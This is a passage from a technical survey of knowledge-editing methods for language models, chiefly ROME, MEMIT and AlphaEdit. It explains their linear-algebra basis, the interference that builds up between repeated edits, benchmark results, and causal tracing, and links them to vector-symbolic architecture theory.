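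C = (1.36, 0.48; 0.48, 0.64), with rows separated by a semicolon

C⁻¹k = (1, −0.75)

The inner product of (1, −0.75) is 1 with Mexico's key and 0.6 − 0.6 = 0 with Japan's, so Japan keeps the yen.

The correction depends on which keys went into C. Add Chile, with the key (0, 1). The table shows what fraction of the change from peso to euro reaches each country:

| Direction u | Mexico | Japan | Chile |
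|---|---|---|---|
| VSA rule: (1, 0) | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| ROME, C from Mexico and Japan: (1, −0.75) | 1 | 0 | −0.75 |
| ROME, C from all three: (1, −0.29) | 1 | 0.37 | −0.29 |

If C leaves out Chile, ROME protects Japan but damages Chile more than the uncorrected rule would. If C includes all three, ROME divides the damage between Japan and Chile. Meng and colleagues estimate C from a sample of Wikipedia text, so ROME protects common kinds of key best.

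### What the new value contains

ROME's key represents Mexico but not the relation, so the value must supply the new currency and preserve what the layer contributes about Mexico's capital, language and so on. Meng and colleagues use gradient descent to find a value v′ that makes the model answer "euro" when a prompt asks for Mexico's currency, and they penalise changes to what the model predicts after "Mexico is a".

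In VSA terms, the subject is the role and its whole record is the filler. VSA theory also has a rule for editing within the record, which is to replace the bound pair of currency and peso with one of currency and euro. ROME doesn't use that rule, so it matches VSA theory only at the outer level, where any linear associative memory would behave the same way.

The method still works well for single facts. Meng and colleagues tested it on CounterFact, their dataset of 21,919 false statements to insert into a model. An edit counts as effective if the model then gives the false answer a higher probability than the true one. For GPT-J, ROME succeeded for 99.9% of the original prompts and 99.1% of paraphrases. After the edits, the model preferred the right answer for 78.9% of prompts about similar subjects, down from 83.0%. After ordinary fine-tuning of one layer, it did so for 10.3%. In one example,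 the researchers used ROME to change Pierre Curie's field to medicine in GPT-2 XL. The model then described Curie as working with other physicians, but still called Robert Millikan an astronomer (he was a physicist). After edits with two other methods, the model described Millikan as working in medicine too.

The edits work in only one direction. Changing the city that a model names for the Space Needle takes one edit, and changing the landmark it names for Seattle takes another. Similarly, models subject to the reversal curse learn each direction separately.

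### Thousands of edits at once

When researchers apply ROME to one fact after another, it works for about 10 edits but gets worse from 32 onwards. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, therefore developed MEMIT, which inserts many facts together. It drops the requirement that each new key return exactly v′, and instead minimises the total error over old and new facts. If the columns of K₁ are the new keys and the columns of R are the differences v′ᵢ − Wkᵢ, the change to W is

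R K₁ᵀ (C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

where C₀ is the estimated covariance of the old keys, multiplied by a weight that sets how much the old facts count. The term K₁K₁ᵀ corrects for overlap among the new keys. ROME's C stays the same throughout a series of edits, so it has no such correction.

For a single new fact, MEMIT's formula gives ROME's change multiplied by s/(1 + s), where s = kᵀC₀⁻¹k. The layer's output for the new key k therefore falls short of v′, especially if k lies in directions that are common among the old keys.

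MEMIT also spreads its edits across several layers (3 to 8 in GPT-J). It first searches for a vector that would produce the new answer if it were placed at the subject's last token in layer 8. Then it edits the layers in order, and each layer supplies an equal share of the change that is still needed. The table gives the results for 10,000 CounterFact edits in GPT-J.

| Method | Edits effective | Paraphrases | Similar subjects unaffected |
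|---|---|---|---|
| No editing | 15.2% | 17.7% | 83.5% |
| ROME, one fact at a time | 50.2% | 50.4% | 50.2% |
| Fine-tuning | 99.4% | 77.0% | 46.9% |
| MEMIT | 98.9% | 88.6% | 73.7% |

Each test compares the probabilities of two answers, so ROME's scores match random guessing. The fine-tuned model scored well on the first test but could no longer write normal text.

### Edits that avoid other keys

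MEMIT trades old facts against new ones, whereas AlphaEdit tries to leave the old ones untouched. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, collect 100,000 keys from facts in Wikipedia as the columns of a matrix K₀. They calculate a matrix P that removes every component lying along these keys, so PK₀ = 0. If Δ is the change to W, they use ΔP instead, and

(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀

In the example with only Mexico and Japan, protecting Japan's key leaves one possible direction, (0.8, −0.6). Scaling it so that its inner product with Mexico's key is 1 gives (1, −0.75), the same as ROME's direction. Protecting both Japan and Chile leaves no direction, so the editor can't change what is stored for Mexico at all.

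Real layers also have far fewer dimensions than the 100,000 protected keys, so the keys will usually have at least a small component in every direction. Fang and colleagues therefore treat a direction as free if its eigenvalue in K₀K₀ᵀ is at most 0.01, which means the keys have little component along it. The guarantee is thus approximate and covers only the sampled keys. An additional term protects facts stored by earlier edits.

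After 2,000 edits in Llama 3 8B, 98.9% of AlphaEdit's changes were effective, compared with 65.7% of MEMIT's. In GPT-J, the gap was about one percentage point. Even with AlphaEdit, the score for similar subjects in Llama 3 fell from 89.5% to 67.9%, so AlphaEdit's projection didn't fully protect them.

### Interference between edits

Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, calculated how the side effects of ROME-style edits add up. After n edits, the output for some other key kⱼ has shifted by

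p(k₁, kⱼ)δ₁ + p(k₂, kⱼ)δ₂ + … + p(kₙ, kⱼ)δₙ

where δᵢ is the change in value made by edit i, and

p(kᵢ, kⱼ) = kᵢᵀC⁻¹kⱼ / kᵢᵀC⁻¹kᵢ

This p is the fraction shown in the table for Japan and Chile. It is zero only if the two keys are orthogonal after *whitening*, a linear transformation that evens out how much the keys use each direction.

Hu and colleagues computed p for every pair of 128 subjects in 11 models, from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B. Most values were close to 0, but a few were large, and larger models tended to have a sharper peak at 0. They take this as a sign that models tend to store facts in orthogonal directions. But in a high-dimensional space, whitening would make most pairs of keys nearly orthogonal however the model arranged them. Hu and colleagues saw no tendency towards orthogonality in the untransformed activations of Llama 3. The result therefore adds little to the case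 for prediction 4, that elementary vectors are nearly orthogonal.

The large values of p are more informative. In the first layer of GPT-J, p was 1.00 for the poet Vladimir Mayakovsky and the dissident Vladimir Bukovsky. Editing that layer to make French Mayakovsky's native language also makes it Bukovsky's. Hu and colleagues attribute such overlaps to closely related knowledge. The spelling may be a simpler explanation, because the key comes from the last token of the name and the model can have added little else to it by the first layer. The names in their other example, "Windows 8.1" and "Mac OS X 10.1", also end the same way.

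They conclude that superposition is the fundamental reason repeated editing fails, and that interference grows linearly with the number of edits. However, if the values of p average zero and the changes δ are unrelated, the sum should grow only with √n, like ordinary crosstalk. Linear growth requires the edits to push in a common direction, and two later papers found signs of this. *More Edits, More Stable* (2026) traces part of the interference to an average direction, which it removes by subtracting the mean. In multimodal models, *Modality-Decoupled Online Recursive Editing* (2026) found that early edits changed varied sets of weights, but later ones kept changing the same small set, mostly in the same direction, and gradually overwrote the earlier edits.

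Similar keys can also make a memory fail well below the capacity calculated for random keys. *Attention Is Not Retention* (2026) reports that a simple linear associative memory collapsed at about 20 facts when their keys were semantically similar. That result concerns memories that a model writes to while it runs, and the paper explicitly doesn't extend it to pretrained weights.

Experiments on real models broadly agree with the interference account. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) describes 2,000 successive MEMIT edits to GPT-J, one fact at a time. The score for similar subjects declined steadily, as it had with ROME, but the model forgot almost three times fewer of its earlier edits than it had with ROME. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) gives a different explanation, that successive edits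 mainly disturb the directions that the model's general abilities depend on. This would still be a kind of crosstalk, but overlap between the keys of individual facts would not be the main cause.

Hu and colleagues' formula could help decide between these explanations, because it predicts the shift for each fact separately. If overlapping keys are the main cause of the damage, the model should first get wrong the facts with the largest predicted shifts. Their case studies show this for a few pairs of subjects, but correct predictions across thousands of facts would be much stronger evidence.

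### Realistic questions

Most of the success rates above come from tests that make editing look easier than it is. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) used editors to correct models' wrong answers to questions such as whom the photographer Grete Stern married. The usual tests use *teacher forcing*, which gives the model the correct earlier words of the answer before it predicts the next one. A model that fails to produce "Horacio" still receives it, and gets credit if it then continues with "Coppola". These tests also cut off the output at the length of the correct answer, which hides any errors that would have followed.

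Yang and colleagues let the models write freely and had another language model judge the answers. The table gives the results for single edits in Llama 3 8B.

| Method | Usual test | Realistic test |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | 98.7% | 69.1% |
| MEMIT | 96.7% | 64.9% |
| Fine-tuning | 100% | 56.0% |
| WISE | 91.0% | 12.1% |
| GRACE | 99.9% | 1.8% |

Across all methods and models, the average fell from about 96% to 39%. Much of that fall comes from WISE and GRACE, which add memory to the model instead of changing its original weights. Models edited with these methods often gave the right answer and then added false information. The two editors that treat an MLP as an associative memory did best in this comparison but still failed on about a third of the questions.

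Success rates fell to about 10% on average when Yang and colleagues made 1,000 edits in a row. Teacher forcing is also still a problem. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that existing editors often do well with teacher forcing but much worse when the model has to continue from its own output.

### Related facts

Changing one fact should often change others. In an example from *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026), a model edited to give the United States a new president should also name a new first lady but keep the same capital. The RippleEdits benchmark tests this. *SUIT* (2025) used it to compare a new editor, also called SUIT, with AlphaEdit and MEMIT on 100 single edits about well-known subjects. The examples about the musician Prince's siblings mostly follow *The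 Anatomy of an Edit* (2026).

| Question after an edit to Prince's sibling | AlphaEdit | SUIT | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is the sibling of Prince Rogers Nelson (his full name)? | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.13 |
| What is the profession of Prince's sibling? | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| Who is the sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Facts that follow logically, such as who the new sibling's sibling is | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.19 |
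| Who is Prince's mother? (should not change) | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.22 |

MEMIT scored surprisingly low on single edits, given how well it did with 10,000 edits in GPT-J, so the settings may not have suited it. The general pattern is still plausible. *ChainEdit* (2025) describes logical consequences as the hardest category, but in this comparison, questions that reach Prince indirectly were even harder.

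The way these editors work may explain the zeros. The question mentions the founder of Paisley Park Records without naming Prince, so the model first has to work out who the founder is, and by then the processing may already have passed the edited layers. A VSA could clean up the intermediate result and look up Prince's record in the same memory. Each transformer layer has its own weights and runs once per token, so an edit in one layer doesn't help with a lookup in a later layer. If this is right, the scores should improve when the model writes out "Prince" before answering. A score of exactly zero for three different methods could also have a simpler cause, such as how the benchmark selects or marks these questions.

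The low scores for logical consequences fit the view that models store facts as separate entries. Replacing one bound pair in a VSA record leaves the other pairs unchanged, even those that contradict the new one. An edit would automatically carry over to related facts only if the model derived them from the edited fact when asked, as the small bilinear models trained by Kim and colleagues may do.

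### Long series of edits

Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, repeated the original AlphaEdit experiments and extended them to 10,000 edits. The table shows the percentage of effective edits, where 50% is chance.

| Model | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 99.3 | 49.0 | 69.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 97.5 | 48.2 | 47.5 |
| GPT-2 XL | 99.5 | 49.2 | 48.5 |
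| GPT-J | 99.8 | 48.3 | 97.8 |

Suresh and Hariharan suggest that the collapse at 5,000 edits may occur because the model runs out of free directions. That would fit the interference account, but GPT-J's recovery does not, because further edits should use up more directions. They leave open whether the recovery is real or an artefact of the evaluation.

General abilities also declined. Llama 3 8B's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from about 0.6 to near 0.1 after 10,000 edits. Its score on XSTest, which checks whether a model refuses unsafe requests but answers harmless ones, dropped sharply after about 5,000. Even at 2,000 edits, the models often wrote incoherent text, although the standard measures of editing success matched those in the original paper. Suresh and Hariharan could not determine whether the editing or a fault in the published code was responsible.

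AlphaEdit also worked well on Qwen2.5 but failed on Phi-3 and Gemma 2. Gemma 2 rescales each MLP's output before adding it to the residual stream. AlphaEdit calculates its weight changes as if that output were added unaltered, so the rescaling may be why it failed on Gemma 2.

### Where to edit

An editor also has to choose a layer. Meng and colleagues based ROME's choice on *causal tracing*, a form of activation patching. For the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", it works like this:

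1. Run the model normally and save its activations.
2. Run it again with random noise added to the embeddings of "The Space Needle", which makes the answer "Seattle" less likely.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore the original activation at one position and layer. The increase in the probability of "Seattle" shows how much that activation contributes.

For 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL completed correctly, noise lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring MLP outputs at the subject's last token, over ten middle layers, raised that probability by up to 6.6 percentage points, while restoring attention outputs at the same token raised it by only 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that middle-layer MLPs retrieve facts about a subject when the model processes its name.

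In GPT-J, tracing a fact to a layer does little to predict how well a ROME edit at that layer will work. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) traced 652 facts and edited them at nine different layers. They measured how far each edit raised the probability of the new answer, as a share of the largest possible increase. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in this score, and adding the tracing results for each fact raised the figure to only 94.8%. At layer 6, ROME's default, edits were slightly less successful for facts with stronger tracing effects there (a correlation of −0.13).

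One reason for caution is that ROME's scores varied little. They averaged above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so much of the 94.7% probably reflects the failure at that one layer. However, Hase and colleagues found much the same with other measures of success, including the effects on paraphrases and similar subjects. They also tried erasing facts, strengthening them, and using other editing methods. In all these variations, tracing explained at most another 3.2% of the variance.

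A distributed code makes this result less surprising. The subject's vector is a sum of contributions from many layers, and later attention heads read the sum. An editor can therefore make the whole change to the sum in one layer, even if other layers supplied the old fact. The old contributions remain, but the new one outweighs them. Hase and colleagues similarly suggest that many layers *could* store a given fact and only some happen to do so. Meng and colleagues had already conjectured that any middle layer could hold any fact. The last layer is an exception because no attention layer comes after it to carry the new information from the subject to the end of the prompt.

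But this explanation needs only addition, or bundling, so it works equally well if each layer looks up facts with nonlinear units and binds nothing. Hase and colleagues also acknowledge that it should matter to some extent where new information enters, because later layers depend on what earlier ones provide.

Binding leads to the more specific prediction that the best layer for editing a fact should be one where the subject's key overlaps little with other keys in that layer, because the edit's side effects depend on this overlap. Hu and colleagues' p measures the overlap, but tracing doesn't.

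### Tools designed from VSA theory

No one appears to have published a benchmark comparison on pretrained models between ROME, MEMIT or AlphaEdit and an editor or locator designed from VSA principles. The probe by Bronzini and colleagues decodes activations and the role–filler edits by McCoy and colleagues change them, but neither method changes weights. The MLP swaps by Garcia and colleagues beat AlphaEdit, but only in one-layer transformers and with a complete list of the stored facts. ROME shares its algebra with VSAs, but the algebra comes from older work on associative memories.

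An editor that made real use of the theory would calculate the new value instead of searching for it. To change the object of relation r from o to o′, it would use

v′ = Wk + Mᵣ(o′ − o)

where Mᵣ is a matrix for the relation, fitted once on other subjects. ROME's or AlphaEdit's formula could then insert v′. If this worked, it would save a lot of time. MEMIT took more than seven hours to make 10,000 edits in GPT-J, partly because it ran a separate search for each fact.

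A fair comparison would use the same models, layers and facts for every editor and count only answers the model writes freely. It would also need a control editor that learns an unrelated vector for each combination of relation and object. The VSA editor would have to succeed on combinations left out of the fitting data, as in McCoy and colleagues' tests. One example is a currency that no country in the fitting data uses.

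Some of the facts should have the same answer. If an edit changes Jack's birthplace to New York, where he already works, a second edit should be able to change his workplace without affecting his birthplace. The comparison should also cover related facts and continue for thousands of edits, where interference matters most.

To test whether key overlap is useful for choosing which layer to edit, one would edit each fact at the layer with the least overlap, then compare the results with edits at the layer chosen by causal tracing and at a fixed default layer. ROME already inserts single facts almost perfectly at its default layer by the usual measure, so any advantage would have to come from doing less damage to other facts.
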